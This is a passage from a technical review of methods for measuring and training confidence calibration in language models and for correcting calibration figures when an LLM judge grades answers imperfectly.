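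o3's mean confidence rose only from 84% to 90%. The error fell much further because RMS error gives so much weight to large gaps. For example, if o3 had originally stated 20% on a tenth of the problems and 91% on the rest, its mean confidence would have been 84% and its RMS error about 25%. Removing a small number of very low confidences is enough to produce most of the improvement.

The calibration errors of the other three models stayed at 3% or 4%. Han and colleagues write that the new prompt did not affect any model's accuracy, but o1's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.3% in their results.

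Larger changes to the request can produce numbers that barely agree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models were asked for their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a decision to answer or pass, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass earned nothing.

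The standard for a stable measure, set before the study began, was a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between formats. The correlation was 0.126 between the number and the label, 0.247 between the label and the decision, and −0.069 between the number and the decision.

Part of the problem is that the models stated at least 90% confidence in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, so there was little variation to correlate with anything else. But their decisions also contradicted their stated confidence. Under these rules, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90% or more.

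### What a readable number is worth

Stated confidence is imperfect even when no judge is involved. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that software scores without a judge or a reference answer. The test gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess.

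With a margin of 1 year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the actual probability did. The study found the same pattern elsewhere, with overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

The five reasoning models did much better than the six chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150, and the correlation between their stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. However, a model can estimate the uncertainty in LifeEval's questions from known statistics. SimpleQA tests whether a model can tell that its own memory is unreliable, which may be harder. On factual questions about software development, *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) found that accuracy rose with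 stated confidence but every model was overconfident, as Wei and colleagues had found on SimpleQA.

Overconfident scores can still be useful if higher scores go with more accurate answers. In *BrowseConf*, web-browsing agents stated far too much confidence, but the answers they gave with less than 70% confidence were almost never right. The researchers therefore chose a confidence threshold on a separate set of questions and had the agent retry, up to ten times, until it reached the threshold. If it never did, they kept its most confident answer.

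On BrowseComp, retrying raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b from 33.8% to 52.1%, with an average of 3.76 attempts per question. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 41.3% with retries and 36.7% with the vote. On the Chinese version of the benchmark, the two methods were within about a point of each other, but retrying needed only two to four attempts.

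### The probability of "True"

In the P(True) method, evaluators show a model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. They measure the model's confidence by the probability it assigns to "True" as the next token.

Two studies can report different calibration errors for P(True) from the same model output because they calculate P(True) differently. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 60% and "False" 20%, with the rest spread over other words. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses the probability of "True" directly, so the confidence is 60%. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) divides that probability by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so the confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

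P(True) needs no extraction, and its values don't cluster at round numbers. But the model is still assessing itself, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that it may give its own answer more confidence than a better-supported answer from another model. The score also depends on which question the model is asked. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* replaces "Is this answer correct?" with a question about whether the information so far is enough to establish that the answer is the only correct one. A lucky guess halfway through a guessing game should score high on the first question and low on the second.

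Another measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, which needs no second call. This works poorly after a chain of reasoning. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it will almost certainly write C in the answer field, however weak the argument was. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, and they reported the results despite this problem. Calibration errors were similar for the two measures, with stated confidence often slightly better. Michael and colleagues could compare them only for GPT-4o and two Llama models, because they could not get usable token probabilities from o3 or the DeepSeek models.

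### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, it is presumably more confident in that answer than if it gives a different one each time. In the 2024 SimpleQA experiment, Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times with random sampling. They grouped identical answers by string matching and used the share of the most frequent answer as the model's confidence.

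Accuracy rose with this frequency for every model. For o1-preview, accuracy roughly matched the frequency, while its stated confidence was too high. But the stated confidence was for a single response, while the frequency was for the most common of 100 answers, which is usually right more often. That higher accuracy could explain part of the apparent improvement in calibration.

String matching could also have made the models look less confident than they were. If 80 of 100 responses name Weghorst, but 50 use his full name and 30 use only his surname, string matching puts his frequency at 50%. The solution is simpler for numerical answers. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* finds the range, no wider than the permitted error, that contains the most samples, and uses the share of samples in it as the confidence.

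The main disadvantage of repeated sampling is the computation it requires. Sampling each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions 100 times takes 432,600 responses. Han and colleagues considered repeated sampling too computationally demanding for difficult reasoning questions, where a single response can be very long. Taking fewer samples makes the measure less precise. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time in the long run, its share in 10 samples will typically be off by about 14 points, compared with fewer than 5 points in 100 samples.

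No number of samples can reveal an error that a model makes every time.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers, but groups them by meaning and takes account of every group. If a share $p_k$ of the samples falls in group $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

The entropy is 0 when every sample means the same thing and grows as the samples spread over more meanings. Suppose 7 of 10 samples name Weghorst. The entropy is 0.61 if the other three all name van Dijk and 0.94 if they name three different players, although agreement is 70% in both cases.

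Grouping answers by meaning usually requires a second model to determine that "Weghorst" and "Wout Weghorst" are the same answer. Comparing every pair of 10 samples takes 45 comparisons. For this reason, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) prefers the share of the most consistent answer, which it treats as a measure that provides similar information with less computation. This saves computation only if something simple, such as a multiple-choice letter, identifies equivalent answers.

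A grouping error changes the confidence directly. For example, if four samples name "Wout Weghorst", three name "Weghorst" and three name van Dijk, the entropy rises from 0.61 to 1.09 when the second model treats the first two answers as different. The second model might also grade the final answer, and an unfamiliar name or an unusual formula could lead it to make both a grouping error and a grading error on the same question.

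Evaluators must convert entropy to a probability before they can compute a calibration error. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* assigns a confidence of 1 to an entropy of 0 and lowers the confidence smoothly as entropy rises. The choice of curve affects the ECE but not the AUROC. When a question has several right answers, a model that has learned all of them may still look uncertain because it may give a different one each time.

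### Probes trained on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers computed while processing text, to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. A common form multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a probability. The probe adds almost no computation, but evaluators need access to the activations and a set of graded answers to train it.

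*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trained such a probe on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. The probe reads the model's activations when the model has finished reasoning and is about to answer. The paper then compared the probe's estimates with the confidence the model stated in the same responses. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | Responses with a readable stated score |
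|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 98.0% |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 90.3% |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 72.3% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 84.9% |

The probe, unlike the stated confidence, had learned from graded answers, so some advantage in calibration was expected. But the probe also discriminated better, raising the AUROC from 0.812 to 0.913 on EntityQuestions and from 0.705 to 0.826 on NQ-open. A simple rescaling of the stated numbers could not have raised the AUROC.

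The probe mainly detected which questions the model could answer. Its AUROC was only 0.650 for distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Using it to choose among several answers worked about as well as a majority vote. On mathematics problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

A judge graded the probe's training answers, so the probe could have learned the judge's mistakes. It would then look well calibrated when the same judge graded the test. The researchers checked 700 grades by hand to limit this risk.

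Some of what a probe learns may come from the question alone. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, then compared them with a classifier that used only the words in the question. At the earliest layer where each probe worked, it failed to beat the word-based classifier in 12 of 24 tests, including 9 of 11 on factual recall. Both may have learned which kinds of question are hard.

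### Separate internal directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Miao and Ungar examined why a model doesn't state a lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong, even when a probe can predict its errors. They studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three open families. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answered a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations.

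In Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating a confidence.

A low cosine alone is weak evidence for this. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two probes can also make correlated predictions when their weights are perpendicular, because the activations are correlated.

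Their intervention gives stronger evidence that the confidence direction affects what the model states. Adding a multiple of a similar direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations raised its mean stated confidence on maths problems from 45.3% to 85.8%, and subtracting it lowered the mean to 18.2%. A two-stage method that estimated accuracy from the activations and then steered the stated confidence to match reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

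The relationship between the directions for high confidence and high accuracy also depended on what the prompt asked for. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the two were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. HLE asks for the answer and the confidence rating in one response. If the effect also occurs in much larger models, a separate confidence question would be safer, but these experiments can't establish that.

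### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty in their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). For an answer with outcome $z$ and stated confidence $q$, the reward is

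$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

A right answer stated at 80% earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best the model can do is state $q = p$, and its expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This expected score rises with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty, the model might score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer. If its best answer had an even chance of being right, its expected score would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it could score 0 by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

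Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model could not answer many of the questions with certainty. The table compares RLCR with other sources of confidence on HotpotQA and on average across six datasets not used in training. The first four rows use the answers of a model trained with the ordinary reward.

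| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probability of answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second model trained to predict correctness | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

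The ordinary model got 63.0% of HotpotQA right, so its scores match those of a model that always states 100% confidence. RLCR was almost as accurate, at 62.1%. The token probabilities had the best AUROC on HotpotQA despite an ECE of 0.36, so evaluators who checked only calibration would have discarded a useful signal. The probe transferred badly here, unlike the one in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. The probe here read the final layer, while the other study got its best results from the middle layers.

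RLCR also asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Giving the ordinary model the same instruction lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. In this case, training changed the stated confidence far more than the instruction did. But the RLCR model's ECE of 0.21 on new datasets is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

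Several later methods build on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* found that stated confidence still varied among answers with the same meaning. It drops the stated number and takes confidence from repeated samples, rewarding a model when its right answers agree with each other and its wrong ones don't.

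Wang and colleagues, who had found stated confidence clustered at a few high values, showed that it remains clustered after this kind of training. A model learns only from the confidences it states during training, and it rarely states low ones. After they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

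To address this, they add a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the percentage of those responses that are right and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 60% of the responses are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. They then train on equal numbers of responses for every target value, so that the model also learns to state low confidence. This improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tested.

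A model can also learn to state the confidence that another method computes, so that users need only the model's text. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* replaced the confidences in a model's own responses with scores from a probe, then trained a base model on the edited text. On new datasets, the ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113.

Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how often it would be right in ten attempts. His preregistered version failed, lowering the AUROC of the model's stated confidence on 1,000 trivia questions from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy by 7.6 points. He had trained only on questions where the most common answer was right, so nearly every example had a high target confidence.

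When Cacioli included the other questions in an unplanned second attempt, the AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 he got from the model's token probabilities. But the model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Its answers were correct 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Its overall accuracy was also 7.5 points lower than before training. Cacioli compares the result with an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples. That figure appears to use the number of correct samples, which requires the reference answers, so a user could not obtain it for a new question.

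### Three signals on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, the probe trained to predict disagreement, and agreement among ten samples on the same 842 questions. They converted the five stated-confidence labels to numbers. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, so higher is better.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier |
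|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score. The models got 28% of these questions right, and after calibration their stated confidence stayed close to that figure. It was therefore accurate on average but did poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement was less well calibrated but had twice the resolution. All three signals did better than stating 28% for every answer, which would give a Brier score of 0.202. The questions come from only 10 of the study's 30 combinations of model and question type, because the others lacked at least one usable signal.

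The methods do not always rank in the same order. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, followed by stated confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19. However, stated confidence worked best for choosing which answers to discard. With so few questions, none of these differences is reliable.

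Obtaining the confidence another way doesn't make models of different accuracy comparable either. Yang and colleagues tested stated confidence, P(True) and agreement on five datasets. They compared pairs of models using only the questions that both got right or both got wrong, which typically left 78% of the questions. With all three methods, the model that looked better calibrated on the full set often looked worse on these matched questions.

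## Checking and correcting a judged calibration figure

Whichever method supplies the confidence, evaluators can measure the judge's mistakes on a human-checked sample, where people also extract the stated confidence and grade the answers. They should check extraction first, because corrections for grading errors work within groups of answers with similar stated confidence, and a misread number puts an answer in the wrong group.

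### Auditing the extraction

Suppose evaluators extract the stated confidence from 2,500 responses with both the judge and a fixed text pattern, and the two disagree on 60 of them. People read all 60, find that the judge was wrong in 15, and correct those values. The pattern and the judge can also make the same mistake, such as taking a number that belongs to one step of the argument, so people should also read a random sample of the responses on which they agree. If they read 300 and find no errors, the error rate among those responses is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one error in 300 about 95% of the time.

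With fixed confidence groups, misreading 1% of the confidences can shift the ECE by at most 2 percentage points, because each misread number can affect both the group the answer leaves and the group it joins. Any errors people missed in this example are therefore too few to explain a large calibration error.

If some responses have no readable confidence, evaluators can compute the score three times, first dropping those responses, then recording their confidence as 0, and then recording it as 100. Suppose 50 of the 2,500 responses lack a confidence and all 50 are wrong. On the rest, the model is overconfident in every group and has an ECE of 20 points. The overall ECE is 20.0 points if the evaluators drop the 50 responses, 19.6 if they record 0, and 21.6 if they record 100.

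These three results don't always include the true value, but a simple limit does. If a share $f$ of the confidences is missing and the ECE on the rest is $E$, then with fixed groups

$$(1-f)E - f \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; (1-f)E + f.$$

Here the limits are 17.6 and 21.6 points. In this case the figure must be at least 19.6, because the missing answers are wrong and can only add to the overconfidence. The range can be much wider for the RMS error.

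Evaluators can compute such a range only if they record which values were missing. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked small judge models for the probability that an answer was right, and entered 0.5 for any reply they couldn't read. They didn't log these failures in their first runs, but when they repeated the runs, they found failure rates of 20.6% for one judge, 14.1% for another and at most 0.3% for the other six. Excluding the failures instead of entering 0.5 changed the average results by at most 0.008 on the Brier scale. The overall failure rate ranged from 1.8% to 10.7% when they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, so evaluators should count failures again whenever they change a prompt.

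### Drawing the human-checked sample

A judge can agree with people on 97% of answers and still distort one part of the calibration curve. Suppose a model gives 900 answers with high confidence and 100 with 50% confidence, and 50 of those 100 are right. If the judge grades the 900 perfectly but marks 30 of the 50 right answers as wrong, the 50% group appears to be only 20% right. A random sample of 100 answers would contain only about ten from this group and about three of the errors, which evaluators could easily attribute to chance. The sample should therefore include enough answers from every confidence level.

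Within each level of stated confidence, people should check answers chosen at random. If they check 10% of the answers without choosing them at random and find 80% of those right, the share of all answers that are right could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, because the unchecked ones could all be wrong or all be right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives such limits and contrasts them with the much narrower estimates that random selection allows. Its method uses stated confidence only to sort answers into groups, so it works even if the confidence is badly calibrated.

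A simulation of 5,000 audits tested ways of dividing the labels among confidence levels, using GPT-5.5's multiple-choice answers, 80.5% of which were right. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when every level got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when labels were divided in proportion to the number of answers at each level. Most answers fell into a few levels, so equal division used too many labels on the rare ones.

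Those results concern accuracy over all answers, whereas a calibration curve shows accuracy at each confidence level. A level with 3% of the answers would get only 6 of the 200 labels, and its measured accuracy could easily be off by 16 points. This hardly affects the ECE, which gives the level a weight of 3%, but it makes that part of the curve unreliable. A reasonable compromise is to check at least 30 answers at each level and divide the remaining labels among the levels in proportion to their size. Evaluators then need to weight each label by the number of answers it represents when they combine the levels.

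### Correcting one confidence group

If a judge has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$, the share of a group it marks right is $\hat a = s\,a + (1-t)(1-a)$, where $a$ is the true share. Collecting the terms in $a$ gives

$$\hat a = (s+t-1)\,a + (1-t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{\hat a + t - 1}{s + t - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening tests. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on a group of answers, and a judge with $s = 0.95$ and $t = 0.80$ marks 70% of them right. The corrected accuracy is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50/0.75, or 66.7%. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grows from 20 to 23.3 points because the judge accepted more wrong answers than it rejected right ones.

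The table applies the same correction to two more groups. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Stated confidence | Judged right | Corrected | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 66.7% | +20 points | +23.3 points |
| 60% | 50% | 40% | +10 points | +20 points |
| 30% | 35% | 20% | −5 points | +10 points |

If the groups are equally large, the ECE rises from 11.7 to 17.8 points. The model had looked underconfident at 30% confidence only because the judge marks a fifth of wrong answers as correct.

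The correction is unreliable when $s + t$ is close to 1 and impossible when it equals 1, because it divides by $s + t - 1$. For a judge with $s = 0.60$ and $t = 0.50$, marking 56% of a group right instead of 55% raises the corrected accuracy from 50% to 60%, so the correction multiplies sampling noise by ten.

A corrected accuracy below 0% or above 100% is a useful warning. A judge with $s = 0.95$ and $t = 0.80$ should mark between 20% and 95% of the answers in any large group as right. If it marks 98% as right, the formula gives 104%. The cause may be chance, if the group is small, or the judge's error rates may be different for that group. Rounding the result down to 100% would hide the problem.

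When the judge's error rates differ between groups, the correction can also make the calibration figure worse without producing an impossible number. The calibrated model discussed earlier gives 500 firm answers at 90% and 500 hedged ones at 60%. If the judge wrongly rejects 30 of the 300 right hedged answers and makes no other mistakes, then over all answers $s$ is 720/750, or 0.96, and $t$ is 1. Dividing the overall judged accuracy of 72% by 0.96 gives the correct 75%. But the same division changes the firm group's correct 90% to 93.75% and the hedged group's 54% to 56.25%, which raises the ECE from 3 points to 3.75 when it should be 0.

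Separate rates for each group would solve this but would require more human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar extension, with separate error rates for short and long responses, but leave it to future work.

### An interval for the corrected accuracy

Evaluators have to estimate $s$ and $t$ from a limited sample, which makes the corrected accuracy less certain than the judged one. If the judge grades $n$ answers and people check $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

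$$\frac{1}{(s+t-1)^2}\left[\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n} + \frac{(1-a)^2\,t(1-t)}{m_0} + \frac{a^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

The first term depends on the number of judged answers, and the other two depend on the human-checked sample, so having the judge grade more answers reduces only the first.

Lee and colleagues build a 95% interval from this formula. To make it reliable for small samples, they first add one success and one failure to the counts behind $s$ and $t$, and about two of each to the judged answers, then shift the centre of the interval slightly. If the group in the first example has 500 answers and people checked 100 right and 100 wrong ones, the interval for its accuracy runs from about 59% to 75%, so the model is overconfident at 90% by about 15 to 31 points.

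In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, these intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals calculated without accounting for the judge's errors almost never did, except at a few accuracy levels where the errors canceled out. On real comparisons between chatbots, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

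Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the human labels. The best ratio of wrong to right answers is roughly

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \frac{1-\hat a}{\hat a}\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{1-s}}.$$

They estimate the error rates from a small pilot, for example ten right and ten wrong answers, and then choose the remaining answers to label. For the group in the example, 200 labels would cover 108 right and 92 wrong answers. When $s$ and $t$ are equal, the formula gives about the same mix as a random sample.

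Nobody knows which answers are right until someone has checked them. Checking only the answers that the judge accepted would find right answers quickly, but it would miss the right answers that the judge rejected, so $s$ would come out as 100%.

The human labels might also be more useful without the judge, since people who can check 200 answers can estimate accuracy directly. With unlimited judged answers and equal $s$ and $t$, Lee and colleagues' correction has a smaller variance than this direct estimate only if both rates exceed about 85%. When both are 90%, its variance is smaller if the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot comparisons met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

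Choi and colleagues made the same comparison for 56 pairs of answering model and judge, and using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet correcting its verdicts would take about four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. A judge that accepted every answer from GPT-5.5 would already be right 80.5% of the time, so a judge can have high accuracy and a low $s + t$. However, these judges did not see the answer key, and a judge that only compares an answer with a reference should do much better.

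### Adjusting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels without estimating $s$ or $t$. It subtracts the judge's average error on the human-checked sample from its average over all answers:

$$\hat a_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \hat a - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat z_j - z_j),$$

where $\hat z_j$ is the judge's verdict on a checked answer and $z_j$ is the human one. If the judge marks 70% of all answers right, and on 200 checked answers it accepts 142 while people accept 136, its average error is 3 points and the adjusted accuracy is 67%.

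A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) compares these methods with the correction based on $s$ and $t$. It proves that for large samples drawn from the same answers, plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction unless the judge is perfect. With the best weight, PPI++ reaches the lowest possible variance.

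They then tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes as the human-checked sample. The judges were weak, with $s + t$ between 1.14 and 1.46. The average width of the 90% intervals was 0.76 to 0.96 for the correction, 0.35 to 0.44 for plain prediction-powered inference, and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. An interval of 0.76 or more is nearly useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. Even the PPI++ intervals were wider than the interval of about 0.25 that the standard formula would give for the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so verdicts from such weak judges seem to have added nothing.

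When the judge has scored many answers, the best method for combining its verdicts with human labels multiplies the variance from the human labels by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For a judge with $s = t = 0.95$ and a group in which half the answers are correct, $\rho$ is 0.9, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about the same precision as 500 human labels alone.

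For right-or-wrong grades, an equally efficient estimate is simple enough to compute by hand. Suppose a judge accepts 700 answers in a group and rejects 300. People check 50 of each and find that 94% of the checked accepted answers and 20% of the checked rejected ones are right. The estimated accuracy is 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 71.8%. Using the same weights to estimate $s$ and $t$ gives 0.916 and 0.851, and the correction also gives 71.8%. The two approaches differ mainly when the human labels come from a different set of answers.

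The correction works better in that situation because it requires only that $s$ and $t$ stay the same, while prediction-powered inference also needs the checked answers to have the same accuracy as the rest. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set that was 50% right and human-checked samples that were between 25% and 75% right, and found that prediction-powered inference became biased while the correction stayed unbiased.

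Confidence groups differ in accuracy by design, so the same problem arises within one benchmark. A judge with $s = t = 0.95$ underestimates accuracy by 4.5 points in a group that is 95% right and overestimates it by 4.5 points in a group that is 5% right. If the two groups are the same size, the average error is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs separate human labels in each group. The correction based on $s$ and $t$ can use one pooled sample if the judge's error rates are the same in every group.

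### From accuracy to calibration error

Lee, Chen, Choi and their colleagues derive intervals for accuracy, win rates and similar averages, but none of the three papers extends them to ECE or RMS error. To extend them, evaluators would need the corrected accuracy of every group, which requires either separate error rates for each group or good evidence that the rates are equal across groups.

Noise in the corrected accuracies also raises calibration errors, just as small groups do. If each group's corrected accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, a perfectly calibrated model would still have a measured ECE of about 3.2 points and a measured RMS error of about 4. Subtracting the estimated variance from each squared gap between confidence and accuracy removes most of this excess from the RMS error. In this example, a measured RMS error of 10 points would become √(100 − 16), or about 9.2.

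The groups' errors are also connected, because if all groups share one estimate of $t$ and it is too low, every corrected accuracy is affected. An interval that combines the groups as if they were independent would be misleading. A bootstrap can account for this by repeatedly resampling, with replacement, both the judged answers and the human-checked ones, and redoing the whole calculation each time. The spread of the results reflects both sources of uncertainty, but the bootstrap doesn't remove the upward bias.

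The Brier score is easier to correct because it is an average over answers, so prediction-powered inference applies to it directly. Suppose the judged Brier score is 0.200 over all answers, and on the human-checked sample it is 0.210 with the judge's data and 0.190 with the human data. Subtracting the 0.020 difference from 0.200 gives an adjusted score of 0.180. If people both extracted the confidence and graded the answer, this subtraction corrects for the judge's extraction and grading errors, even if those errors depend on the stated confidence.

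If grading errors are random, dividing AUROC's measured distance from 0.5 by PPV + NPV − 1 recovers the true distance. If the judge penalises hedged answers, this correction can move AUROC further from its true value.

### Human graders also make mistakes

All of these methods assume that the human labels are correct. Choi and colleagues analyze what happens when some are wrong. If people accept 95% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, and 80% of the answers in a group are right, people will mark 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 76.6% of the group as right. The formula for correcting a judge also works for people, but it needs a smaller set of answers whose correctness experts have settled. Collecting more ordinary labels doesn't remove the uncertainty about the human error rates. This part of the paper is theoretical. The paper's experiments used answer keys instead of human graders, so they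 don't measure how often people err.

Choi and colleagues correct a judge using imperfect human labels, assuming that people and the judge make mistakes independently. A wrong reference answer violates this assumption. If people and the judge both follow it, they agree on the wrong grade and the sample shows no error. Reviewers can avoid this by looking up the facts without seeing the reference answer, as Feng and colleagues' annotators did.

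### A correction from another task

Error rates can change from one set of answers to the next, so it is risky to save labels by reusing old rates. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini's specificity was 0.74 for one pair of chatbots, 0.50 for another and 0.44 for a third. Each estimate is based on only a few dozen votes, so part of the difference is noise.

Afrin and Shihab studied transfer on a larger scale, though for a different kind of correction. Their judges gave each answer a probability of being right, and Afrin and Shihab fitted curves to calibrate these probabilities. They fitted each curve on one of eight tasks and applied it to another, across 13 judges and 1,176 transfers. In the main set of 448 transfers, a two-parameter curve called Platt scaling made the Brier score worse 34% of the time. Fitting the same kind of curve on 16 labels from the new task reduced that to 12%.

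Temperature scaling, a simpler one-parameter curve, made results worse in 13% of transfers, and in 9% when fitted on the new task's labels. Simple corrections therefore seem to transfer better, but a few labels from the new task still help. Each test set had only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single transfer.

Similar accuracy on two tasks does not show that a correction fitted on one will work on the other. The difference in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.25 with the effect of transferred Platt scaling, and the margin of error included zero. The correlation was 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Evaluators who change the benchmark, answering model or judge prompt should check a new sample.

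### The judge's own confidence

Judges are often overconfident too, so checking only the verdicts that a judge was unsure about can miss errors. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models to choose the better of two responses and state their confidence. o3-mini, the model family that grades HLE, was right 74.3% of the time with an ECE of 16.0 points, and GPT-4o was right 49.7% of the time with an ECE of 39.3 points. This task was harder than comparing an answer with a reference, so these figures probably overstate the problem for HLE.

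A judge that looks well calibrated on an easy task can also be poorly calibrated on a harder one. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that the stated confidence of one 8-billion-parameter judge had an ECE of 0.007 on an easy benchmark and 0.263 on a harder one, where the judge was still highly confident but less accurate. A probe of the judge's internal activations had an ECE of 0.190 on the easy benchmark and 0.135 on the harder one, so it was better calibrated than the stated confidence only on the harder benchmark.

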